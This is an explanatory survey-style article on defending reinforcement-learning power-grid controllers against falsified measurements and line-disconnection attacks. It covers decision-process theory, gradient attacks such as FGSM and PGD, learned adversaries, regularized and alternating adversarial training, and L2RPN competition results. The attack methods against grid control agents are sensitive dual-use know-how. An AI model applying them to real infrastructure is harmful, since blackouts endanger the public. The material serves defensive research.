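# Defending reinforcement-learning power-grid controllers against attack: adversarial training, robust decision processes, smoothing and distillation

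## What do these controllers do, and how can they be attacked?

A power grid carries electricity from generators to consumers over lines that meet at substations. Transmission grids cover long distances at high voltage, and distribution grids deliver power to customers at lower voltage. Operators cannot send power from a chosen plant to a chosen town, because the flow divides over the connected lines according to physical laws. When one line disconnects, its share of the flow moves to the others. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, list three constraints that operators must always meet: every line stays within its thermal limit, voltages stay within a safe range, and generation matches consumption. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and protective equipment may then disconnect it, which increases the load on neighbouring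 lines. A chain of such disconnections is called a cascading failure and can end in a blackout.

Wind and solar power make power flows harder to predict, and optimization software has difficulty handling the number of possible responses. Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high reward. Most of these agents are neural networks that take in grid measurements and output control commands. They train in simulators, where a blackout does no harm.

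### One decision on a small grid

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). A toy grid from *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021) shows its parts. The grid has four substations, two generators, two consumers and four lines, each with a thermal limit of 100 megawatts. Suppose one line is carrying 110 megawatts.

The *state* $s_t$ consists of the flow on each line, the output of each generator, the demand of each consumer and how everything is connected at time $t$. The *action* $a_t$ is what the agent does in response. For example, it might move one end of a line to a different busbar (a conductor inside a substation to which equipment connects) so that the power takes another route. The *transition function* $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state. In a simulator, it comes from the power-flow equations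 and changes in demand and weather. The *reward* $r(s_t,a_t)$ is a number that measures how good the step was. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used a constant minus the operating cost while the grid ran, and zero in a blackout.

A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Its quality shows in the *value function*, the reward that the agent can expect to collect from a given state onward:

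$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma\, r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\,\right]$$

Here $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$ are the rewards of successive steps when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that each step without a blackout brings a reward of 1, that a blackout ends all further reward, and that $\gamma$ is 0.99. A state then has a value of about 9.6 if the agent survives ten steps from it, and almost 100 if it survives 864 steps, which is three days at five minutes a step. So the agent has a reason to accept a slightly lower reward now if that prevents a blackout later.

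The value function also satisfies a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Some algorithms, such as deep Q-networks (DQN), use this equation to estimate the value of every action and then pick the action with the highest value. Others, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjust the policy directly, and actor-critic methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC) learn a policy and a value function together.

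All of this takes for granted that the agent reads the true state. That assumption is the one an attacker can break most cheaply.

### Four control tasks

Most work on attacks and defenses concerns four tasks, which differ in speed, the equipment controlled and what counts as failure.

The best known is *topology control*, in which the agent relieves overloads by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE launched a competition series for it, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), which now runs on RTE's open-source simulator Grid2Op. Each simulation step covers five minutes. The main measurement is the loading ratio $\rho$, the flow on a line divided by its thermal limit, so the overloaded line in the toy grid has a $\rho$ of 1.1. According to the Grid2Op documentation, the simulator by default disconnects a line after two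 steps above its limit and keeps it disconnected for ten. It also disconnects a line immediately if the flow passes a set multiple of the limit (a "hard overflow" in the Grid2Op source code). The episode ends in "game over" when a consumer or generator loses its connection.

Controlling a grid is difficult because there are so many possible actions. Van der Sar and colleagues counted about 65,000 topology actions on a competition grid of 36 substations. By default, an agent may change only one substation and one line per step. Most entrants added hand-written rules to the neural network, such as reconnecting a lost line as soon as possible, or leaving the grid alone until some line's $\rho$ passes a threshold, on average about 0.93. These rules depend on the same measurements as the network, so a falsified $\rho$ could keep such an agent idle while a line overheats.

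*Volt-var control* takes place on distribution feeders, the lines that branch out toward customers. Voltage drops along a feeder, and the agent corrects it with voltage regulators, switchable capacitors and batteries. It does this partly by adjusting reactive power (the "var"), the component of alternating-current power that does no net work but strongly affects voltage. Engineers express voltage in *per unit*, the actual voltage divided by the nominal one, so 1.0 is the nominal voltage anywhere on the grid. *PowerGym* (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021) provides a test environment for the task, with feeders from 13 buses to 8,500 nodes (a bus is a connection point in the grid) and one action per hour over a day. It follows the US standard in allowing voltage to vary by plus or minus 5%, or from 0.95 to 1.05 per unit. Its reward penalizes voltage violations, power losses and the equipment wear caused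 by frequent switching. In the experiments of *A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment* (2022), the conflict between lower losses and steadier voltage led to long-lasting violations, with no attacker present.

*Emergency load shedding* is much faster and more drastic. After a fault such as a short circuit, voltages can stay low for seconds and then collapse, and cutting off some customers may be the only way to keep the rest supplied. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that decides once a second, at each controlled bus, whether to shed 10% of the initial load. The voltage must recover to 0.7 per unit as soon as the fault clears, to 0.8 after 0.33 seconds, to 0.9 after half a second and to 0.95 after 1.5 seconds. The reward is negative while voltages fall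 short of this curve. Once they meet it, the reward is the percentage of load still connected, which discourages the agent from shedding more than it must.

In *energy scheduling*, mostly money is at risk. *Enhancing Cyber-Resilience in Integrated Energy System Scheduling with Demand Response* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that runs a local system supplying electricity, gas and heat. The agent reads the charge in the storage units, market prices, wind output and demand. Each hour it sets the boiler, the gas turbine, the plant that turns electricity into gas, and customer prices. Its reward is the operator's profit minus penalties for unbalanced supply and abrupt changes.

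### Attacks on measurements and attacks on lines

An *observation attack* falsifies the agent's readings without changing the grid itself. The agent receives $s_t+\delta_t$ in place of $s_t$ and picks an action suited to that false state, but the grid evolves from the true one. Researchers call a decision process with such an adversary built in a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). Power engineers knew of this threat, which they call false data injection, long before they used neural networks. Control centers screen for it by checking whether measurements fit a physical model of the grid and rejecting data whose mismatch exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues point out that attackers can design false data to pass that check.

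These attacks cause damage through the agent's own commands. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (2022), the attacker alters readings to push a load-shedding agent toward shedding nothing, and the voltage then fails to recover. Li and colleagues modeled an attacker who distorts indoor temperature readings, so the scheduling agent plans for the wrong heat demand.

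A *line attack* disconnects a power line, which weakens the grid itself but leaves the measurements accurate. This kind of attack grew out of the *N-1 principle*, an old planning rule that a grid must keep running after losing any single component, whatever the cause. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, used the rule to design an opponent for the L2RPN competition. Their opponent cuts one line at a random moment, at most once every 24 hours, and keeps it out for four hours. It chooses among ten lines and favors those that are more heavily loaded than usual. Pan and colleagues replaced this fixed procedure with a second reinforcement-learning agent, which learned where to attack by receiving the negative of the grid agent's reward.

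A defense against one of these attacks won't necessarily work against the other. To withstand false readings, a policy should give nearly the same command for nearly the same input, since an attacker may have caused any small difference. In an outage, the readings are correct but change sharply, and the agent must find a configuration it may rarely have needed before. Training on outages teaches this, but nothing in that training makes the network less sensitive to small input errors, because all the readings are correct. A policy made too insensitive to false data could also respond too weakly to a real overload. Some protection may carry over, but only an experiment with both attacks can establish how much.

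Every such experiment has to limit the attacker with a *perturbation budget*, or the attacker always wins. For observation attacks, the budget is usually a bound $\|\delta_t\|_p\le\epsilon$ on the size of the falsification, and the choice of $p$ determines whether the bound applies to each reading separately, to all readings together or to the number of altered readings. Even a budget as small as 5% can matter a great deal. It lets a true voltage reading of 0.96 appear as anything from 0.912 to 1.008, so a bus just inside the band can look like a clear violation or perfectly healthy. For line attacks, the budget limits how often the attacker strikes and where. Pan and colleagues allowed one attack every 50 steps, on about a sixth of the lines, and excluded lines whose loss would black out the grid immediately.

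Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the agent's internal parameters. A *black-box* attacker does not, but may be able to submit inputs and watch the outputs, or may train a substitute agent, find an attack that works on it and use the same attack on the original. Researchers call this second method a transfer attack.

Two standard recipes for observation attacks recur throughout the literature. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) computes in which direction each reading would have to move to worsen the agent's decision, and shifts all of them that way in one step. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps of the same kind and after each one pulls the result back inside the budget:

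$$s^{(j)}=\Pi_{[s-\epsilon,\,s+\epsilon]}\left(s^{(j-1)}-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g^{(j)})\right)$$

Here $\hat g$ is the gradient of the attacker's objective, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects the result back onto the set of allowed perturbations. PGD usually finds stronger attacks than FGSM, so resisting FGSM alone is weaker evidence that a defense works.

### How researchers measure the damage

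For voltage tasks, the natural measure is the number of *voltage violations*, the buses and time steps at which the voltage is outside the permitted band. But a count treats voltages of 0.949 and 0.80 per unit alike, so some researchers report the size of the violation instead. Fan and colleagues add up how far the worst voltage at each node lies outside the band.

For topology control, the simplest measure is the number of steps survived before a blackout. L2RPN also has a normalized score from −100 to 100, where −100 is an immediate blackout, 0 is the result of an agent that does nothing, 80 is a completed scenario, and anything above 80 is a saving in operating cost. Omnes and colleagues score the do-nothing agent 0 both with and without an opponent, whereas Pan and colleagues fix 0 at the do-nothing result without attack, so the same score under attack means different things in the two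 papers. Raw rewards are even harder to compare across papers because researchers design their own reward functions. Van der Sar and colleagues advise rerunning rival agents under a common one.

Each of these is considered alongside *nominal performance*, the agent's result when nobody is attacking. A controller will run without being attacked most of the time, so a defense that ruins nominal performance is hard to justify, however well it works under attack.

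### An early warning

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) was one of the early works to measure how observation attacks affect grid agents. The attacker could query the agent but did not know its parameters. It estimated the gradient by nudging each reading up and down and comparing the outputs, then ran projected gradient descent (PGD) within a budget of 5% of the normalized state. Finding an attack took less than half a second per step, well within the five minutes between the agent's actions.

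On the L2RPN task, the attack cut an undefended agent's average reward from 202 to 42 and its average survival from about 18 steps to 5. Random noise of the same size lowered the reward only to 169, so most of the harm came from the carefully chosen direction of the attack. These figures need some caution because they cover a single agent over 200 test samples, with a spread nearly as large as the average. The agent was also weak before the attack, since 18 steps is only an hour and a half of operation.

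The results for voltage control were similar. In that task, the agents set the power injected by generators and batteries, and rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. On a 39-bus test grid, the attack lowered a PPO agent's reward from −2.9 to −15.4. The same attack lowered the reward of a conventional controller, which plans with a simplified physical model of the grid, only from −1.4 to −2.4. Chen and colleagues tested no defense, but they argued that designers of learning-based controllers should make security an objective.

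## How does a state-adversarial decision process change the learning problem?

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), a precise mathematical formulation of observation attacks. Much of the later work on such attacks builds on it, though grid studies do not always follow its definition.

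An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP plus a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$. This set contains every false state the adversary may show when the true state is $s$, usually all states within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. At each step the adversary $\nu$ looks at $s$ and picks a false state $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The agent sees only $\nu(s)$ and draws its action from $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$. The next state and the reward depend on the true state $s$ and the chosen action.

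### A voltage controller with false readings

For example, suppose a controller can raise the voltage at a bus by 0.02 per unit, and does so whenever its reading is at or below a threshold $T$. The permitted band is 0.95 to 1.05. The true voltage before the controller acts lies between 0.93 and 1.05, so one step up always brings a low voltage back into the band. The controller can err by failing to raise a voltage below 0.95, or by raising a voltage above 1.03 and pushing it above 1.05. With accurate readings, any $T$ from 0.95 to 1.03 avoids both errors.

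Now let an adversary shift the reading by up to $e$. A true voltage just under 0.95 can appear as almost $0.95+e$, so $T$ must be at least that high. A true voltage just over 1.03 can appear as little more than $1.03-e$, so $T$ must be no higher than that:

$$0.95+e\;\le\;T\;\le\;1.03-e$$

An error of 0.02 leaves the range from 0.97 to 1.01. At 0.04 only $T=0.99$ remains, and beyond that no threshold is safe.

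Protecting the lower limit makes the controller less efficient. Each step up in voltage is a switching operation that wears the equipment, so an operator who trusted the readings would choose $T=0.95$ and act only when necessary. With $e=0.02$ the threshold has to be 0.97, so the controller also raises voltages between 0.95 and 0.97 unnecessarily. If the voltages are spread evenly over 0.93 to 1.05, it acts in a sixth of all time steps at $T=0.95$, a third at 0.97 and half at 0.99. The extra switching also happens on days without an attack, because the controller cannot tell which days those are. The drop in efficiency depends on what the operator wants. If 0.99 had been the best threshold anyway, say because higher voltages reduced losses, robustness up to $e=0.04$ would not reduce efficiency.

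When $e$ exceeds 0.04, no rule based on the current reading alone can always be right. At $e=0.05$, for example, a reading of 0.99 can come from a true voltage of 0.94, which must be raised, or from 1.04, which must not be. Flipping a coin fails half the time in each case. The agent has to use other information, such as the voltages at neighboring buses, the line flows or its earlier readings, and this helps only where the attacker can't falsify it consistently. If the attacker adds 0.05 to every voltage reading at every step, the false history looks about as plausible as the true one, so remembering it helps little, though a single protected meter could expose the shift.

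### Finding the worst adversary and the best policy

For a fixed policy $\pi$, Zhang and colleagues showed that the value under the worst possible adversary satisfies its own Bellman equation:

$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V_\pi(s')\right]$$

The false state $\hat s$ appears only inside the policy, while the transitions and rewards depend on the true state $s$. The minimum selects the most harmful false state. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the correct values, because each application multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

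The equation has this simple form because the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its states are the true states, its actions are the false readings, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent's policy is fixed, so it is part of the adversary's environment. By standard MDP theory, a deterministic worst-case adversary therefore exists, and anyone with a reinforcement-learning algorithm can train an attacker.

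Finding the best policy is harder in an SA-MDP. An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is at least as good as every other from every state, but Zhang and colleagues proved that an SA-MDP may have no such policy among those that react only to the current reading. Their counterexample has three states arranged in a circle and two actions, "stay" and "move on". The reward is 1 for moving on from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. With accurate readings and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent should leave state 1 and stay in state 2 or 3, which gives a discounted return of 100 from any starting state.

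Suppose the adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one. If it shows state 2 when the truth is state 1, and state 1 otherwise, the policy that was worth 100 always takes the wrong action and earns 0. An agent that ignores its readings and flips a coin earns 50 from every state, whatever the adversary does. An agent that always stays earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must stay there with certainty whatever state the adversary shows it, including state 1. Such a policy also stays when the agent really is in state 1, where it earns 0, less than the coin flip earns. No policy is therefore best from every state.

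Zhang and colleagues left open whether a policy with memory could escape this result. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to prove that there may be no policy that is best from every state, even among those that use the full history of readings and actions. The paper also proves that a best policy exists once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. This policy forms a Nash equilibrium with the adversary, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The negative result is therefore less serious for a grid than it sounds, since operators know roughly which conditions a controller starts from. However, the paper's algorithm for computing such a policy handles small games and 12-step lookahead in the Atari game Freeway, which are much simpler than controlling a transmission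 grid.

### From a bound on the damage to a training penalty

Since a best policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues turned to limiting the damage. They measured how much a false reading changes the agent's behavior by the total variation distance $D_{TV}$ between two action distributions. This is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. The loss under the worst adversary then has an upper bound:

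$$\max_s\left\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\right\}\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ depends only on $\gamma$ and on $R_{\max}$, the largest reward in absolute value:

$$\alpha=2R_{\max}+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) points out that the original proof omits a division by $1-\gamma$ in the first term, so the constant should be $\alpha=2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The correction makes little practical difference. For $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, it raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000.

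Either number makes the bound very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 100, so the bound rules out nothing unless false readings change the action probabilities by less than half a percent. One reviewer asked in the NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2020) whether $(1-\gamma)^2$ could become $1-\gamma$, which would make the bound about a hundred times tighter. A grid with blackouts shows that it could not. Suppose each step without a blackout earns a reward of 1, and false readings give an otherwise safe agent a 1% chance per step of a switching action that causes a blackout. Because a blackout ends the episode, this small change in behavior cuts the agent's value from 100 to $1/(1-0.99\times0.99)$, or about 50, whereas the tighter bound would allow a loss of only 2.

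The bound is useless as a guarantee for most agents, but it does justify a training method. If the action distribution barely moves when the reading moves within $B(s)$, the adversary can do little harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty on that movement, called a *policy regularizer*, to the usual training objective, with weight $\kappa$. They replaced the maximum over all states with a sum over the states the agent visits in training, which is easier to optimize. The remaining details depend on the algorithm.

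PPO, as used here, draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that does not depend on the state. The total variation distance is awkward to compute, so Zhang and colleagues used a standard inequality, $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, to replace it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, that divergence depends only on the distance between their means:

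$$\mathcal R_{\text{PPO}}=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) always outputs a single action, so two slightly different outputs have no overlap and a distance of 1. Imagining a little Gaussian noise on each action fixes this. For small changes the distance is then proportional to the gap between the two actions, and the penalty becomes

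$$\mathcal R_{\text{DDPG}}\propto\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|_2$$

Because a DQN simply takes the action with the highest estimated value $Q$, a false reading either changes the choice or does nothing. Here the penalty protects the choice itself. With $a^*$ as the preferred action at the true state and a small margin $c$,

$$\mathcal R_{\text{DQN}}=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*),\;-c\Big\}$$

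The term is positive when some false reading makes another action score higher than $a^*$, and it stops affecting training once $a^*$ leads by $c$ everywhere in $B(s)$. This version suits the discrete switching actions of topology control, while the other two suit continuous actions such as setting a battery's output.

All three require the computer to search for the worst $\hat s$ repeatedly throughout training. Zhang and colleagues tried two search methods. Gradient search with added noise is simple but may miss the worst case. Convex relaxation replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with simple bounds, which give a range guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce on $B(s)$. Training then minimizes the top of that range. Convex relaxation takes more computation (about 50 hours per Atari game, against 40 with gradient search and 15 with no penalty), but it can also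 certify individual decisions, as policy smoothing can. On the Atari game Pong, the trained network provably kept its action on every frame tested. On the more complicated RoadRunner, this held for just under half of the actions.

Another NeurIPS reviewer raised what seems to be the main worry about these penalties: a policy may need to change sharply. In the voltage example with $e=0.02$, the controller must always raise the voltage at readings below 0.97 and always hold it at readings above 1.01. Its probability of raising has to fall from 1 to 0 over a span of 0.04, so at some reading a false shift of 0.02 changes that probability by at least half. With $e=0.01$, the corresponding minimum is a sixth. A larger budget requires a sharper switch, but the penalty is then computed over a larger $B(s)$ and favors a flatter one. Every safe controller in the example looks fragile by the measure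 in the bound, although the adversary cannot make any of them violate the voltage limits.

### Why ordinary adversarial training fell short

An obvious alternative to the penalty was to adapt the usual defense from image classification, which is to attack the network during training and teach it the correct label for the perturbed images. Zhang and colleagues tried the equivalent for reinforcement learning, in which the agent simply learns from falsified observations, and found that the method often failed.

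The regularizer was tested on simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, ordinary PPO scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. An agent trained with attacks on half its steps scored 174 even without an attack. PPO with the regularizer scored about 3,700 without an attack and 1,224 under attack. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an adversarially trained DQN still scored −21 under attack, while the regularized one scored 21.

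A likely reason is that an agent's actions determine which states it sees next, whereas a classifier's answers don't change its training images. If attacks during training keep making a robot fall over, it rarely reaches the states from which it could learn to walk. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to adversarial training, because the attack used to train the PPO agents searched for readings that made the situation seem bad, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that such readings don't necessarily trigger a bad action.

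### Training against a learned adversary

A year later, part of the same group trained a much stronger adversary. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used the result that the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP and trained the adversary with PPO. It sees the true state, outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Training it requires running the agent many times but doesn't require the agent's parameters.

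The learned adversary did far more damage than earlier attacks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, undefended PPO scored 7,117 without an attack. The strongest earlier attack cut that to 489, so the robot hardly moved. The learned adversary cut it to −660 by making the robot run backward. It also did more harm to agents trained with the regularizer, whose score on the four-legged robot Ant fell to 2,511, compared with 3,412 under the best earlier attack. A defense can therefore look better than it is if nobody trains a new attacker against it.

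Zhang and colleagues built on this with a defense called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which trains the agent against a fixed adversary, then the adversary against a fixed agent, and repeats. Against a fixed adversary, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which it sees only an unreliable signal of the state. Good policies for such problems generally use memory. On a small grid of squares with traps, where the adversary could report a neighboring square, the policy that was optimal without an attack repeatedly walked into a trap. A solver that knew the adversary's strategy found a policy with eight internal memory states that earned an almost perfect score.

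Such solvers cannot handle large problems, so ATLA gives the agent a recurrent network (an LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. The table shows average scores without an attack and under the most damaging of hundreds of adversaries. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
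|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defense | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Adversarial training with an older attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| PPO with the policy regularizer | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and regularizer | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

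Adversarial training with the older attack produced a Hopper agent here that scored 2,755 when not attacked, whereas the agents in the 2020 experiments had collapsed. Under attack, it still did worse than an agent with no defense. The collapse may therefore have been specific to the earlier setup, but the weakness under strong attacks appeared both times. Memory alone did not help either, as an LSTM agent trained without an adversary scored −886 on HalfCheetah under attack.

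Combining ATLA with the regularizer gave the best results under attack on all four robots. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two methods address different weaknesses. A neural network may react erratically to tiny changes in its input, which the regularizer corrects. The policy may also be a bad plan when readings are unreliable, like the threshold $T=0.95$ in the voltage example, and a smoother network doesn't fix that. On Hopper, they tried increasing the regularizer's weight but never matched ATLA, and the score without an attack fell to 1,436 at the largest weight.

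### Does robustness have to cost normal performance?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that a state-adversarial decision process does not, in principle, change the learning problem. In the version they consider, the adversary can only show states that have the same optimal action as the true state, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack. They also argue that this assumption excludes only a negligible share of states in complex tasks.

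That assumption is much less convincing for voltage control than for a video game, where it seems reasonable because changing each pixel by a barely visible amount rarely changes the right move. If the efficient threshold is 0.95 and $e$ is 0.02, the adversary can change the apparently optimal action at every true voltage from 0.93 to 0.97, a third of the range in the example. Those are also the voltages where the controller's decision matters most. The assumption would be more reasonable for a grid that usually runs far from its limits.

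Even where the two goals agree in theory, training may not reach a policy that meets both. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared standard training with training against the strongest adversary on the same four robots. Without an attack, the adversarially trained policies scored 32% to 72% lower than the standard ones. Under attack, the adversarially trained policies did much better, with a worst score on Ant of 1,648, compared with −3,107 for standard training. The researchers argue that a very strong adversary creates many mediocre policies that no small change can improve, and that gradient-based training gets stuck at one of them. They got better results by adjusting the adversary's strength during training.

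Training also requires deciding how much robustness to aim for. Researchers usually choose the regularizer's weight $\kappa$ by trying several values, then keep it fixed throughout training. Andam and colleagues instead maximize normal performance subject to a minimum performance under attack, raising the weight while the agent misses that minimum and lowering it once the agent meets it. This may be the more natural formulation for a utility, because an engineer can say how many violations are tolerable but would not know a good value of $\kappa$.

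### When the attacker changes the grid itself

The SA-MDP is easy to confuse with an older model, the *robust MDP*, in which the agent reads the true state but does not know exactly how the system will respond. According to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a robust MDP replaces the single transition function with a set of possible ones, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the usual reason for the uncertainty, which is that designers work from simplified theory or limited data. On a grid, the model might have the wrong line parameters, or customers might respond to voltage differently than expected.

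In the simplest version, the worst case can be chosen separately for every combination of state and action, a condition called $(s,a)$-rectangularity. The Bellman equation is then

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

where $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the set of possible next-state probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that rectangularity lets slightly modified versions of the classical algorithms compute optimal policies efficiently. An SA-MDP allows no such shortcut because the agent cannot choose its action for each true state separately. Every true state that could have produced a given reading gets the same response, and the voltage example becomes impossible when two of those states need opposite actions.

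Suppose the same voltage controller gets accurate readings, but a step up adds anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03 instead of exactly 0.02. It must now avoid stepping up when the voltage is above 1.02, and one step is sure to correct a low voltage only if that voltage is at least 0.94. Any threshold from 0.95 to 1.02 is safe within those limits. The uncertainty narrows the choice of threshold, but the controller can still tell 0.94 from 1.04, so it does not need memory or extra sensors.

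A line attack is closest to a third model, in which an opponent takes its own physical actions and both sides see the true state. Pan and colleagues trained a second reinforcement-learning agent to disconnect lines, and it is an opponent of this kind. If its strategy is fixed, the grid agent faces an ordinary MDP with a harsher environment. A fixed opponent that falsifies readings leaves the grid agent with a partially observable problem, which is much harder. That is one reason to expect training against outages to be easier than training against falsified readings. The usual limits on attacks complicate the theory, though. Pan and colleagues' attacker may strike only once every 50 steps, so its options depend on when it last struck, and the ordinary MDP description holds only if the state includes a countdown to the next possible attack.

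## Does training against line outages keep the grid running?

Training against line outages keeps a simulated grid running longer, but the trained agents still black out when an attacker chooses its lines well. The clearest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who raised average survival under a learned attacker from about four hours to about 28 hours in three-day scenarios. Most other researchers have compared agents that differ in far more than their training, or have tested them only on a grid that was not under attack.

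### The competition opponent

Grid operators have traditionally prepared for outages by simulating the loss of each single line over the coming hours and changing their plans if the result is an overload. Omnes and colleagues point out that operators are moving from updates every three hours to updates every 15 minutes, which leaves too little time to simulate every outage. They proposed training an agent on many outages offline, so that it might keep the grid ready for the next one without simulating anything during operation.

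The opponent they designed for the L2RPN competition cuts one of ten lines for four hours in every 24. It had to meet two aims that conflict. Its attacks should be dangerous, but they should also fall fairly evenly on all ten lines, because that is more realistic and makes the opponent harder for participants to predict. As a compromise, the opponent picks the hour of each attack uniformly at random and then picks the line with a probability that depends on its loading:

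$$P(\text{cut line } i)\;\propto\;\frac{\rho_{i,t}}{\alpha_i}$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the line's loading ratio at that moment and $\alpha_i$ is its average loading ratio over time. Suppose one line usually runs at 0.4 and is now at 0.6, while another always runs at 0.9. The first gets a weight of 1.5 and the second a weight of 1, even though the second is much closer to its limit. In the long run, the opponent therefore attacks all ten lines about equally often.

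The opponent is gentler than a real attacker in one respect. The simulator already takes the ten lines out of service for maintenance, and Omnes and colleagues chose them so that agents would have experienced losing them before. They note that an agent able to withstand the best opponent the rules allow can withstand every other one. Withstanding a weaker opponent gives no such guarantee, and they knew that their fixed opponent was probably not the best one. They did not train an opponent, because they would have needed reliable and diverse agents to train it against.

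### What the competition scores show

Omnes and colleagues tested whether training against this opponent helps, using four strong agents from two L2RPN competitions held in 2020. The NeurIPS robustness competition included an opponent, while the WCCI competition did not. They ran all four agents with and without the opponent, along with simple baselines such as reco_powerline, which reconnects lines.

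| Agent | Built for | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | NeurIPS, with opponent | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| binbinchen | NeurIPS, with opponent | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| lujixiang | NeurIPS, with opponent | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI, no opponent | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| reco_powerline | baseline | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The opponent lowered rl_agnet's score by about 10 points and zenghsh3's by about 39. Omnes and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training works, but they say one strong agent from the opponent-free competition is not enough evidence to be sure.

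More agents of the same kind would not settle the question either, because the teams changed almost everything. According to van der Sar and colleagues, entrants in the WCCI competition could only rearrange the grid's connections, while entrants in the NeurIPS competition could also change generator output. This gave the NeurIPS agents an extra way to relieve an overloaded line after an outage. The algorithms differed too. The NeurIPS winner used a neural network to propose a handful of actions, simulated each one and took the least risky, and its developers tuned the network with evolutionary strategies. The runner-up cut the list of possible actions to 208, trained a network to imitate a greedy search over them, and then applied PPO.

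Part of the gap between 19.1 and 61.1 may also come from what one group learned between the two competitions. Van der Sar and colleagues believe that the second-placed WCCI entry was a forerunner of the NeurIPS winner. The WCCI entry was probably zenghsh3, since a Hongsheng Zeng co-wrote the paper on the winning agent.

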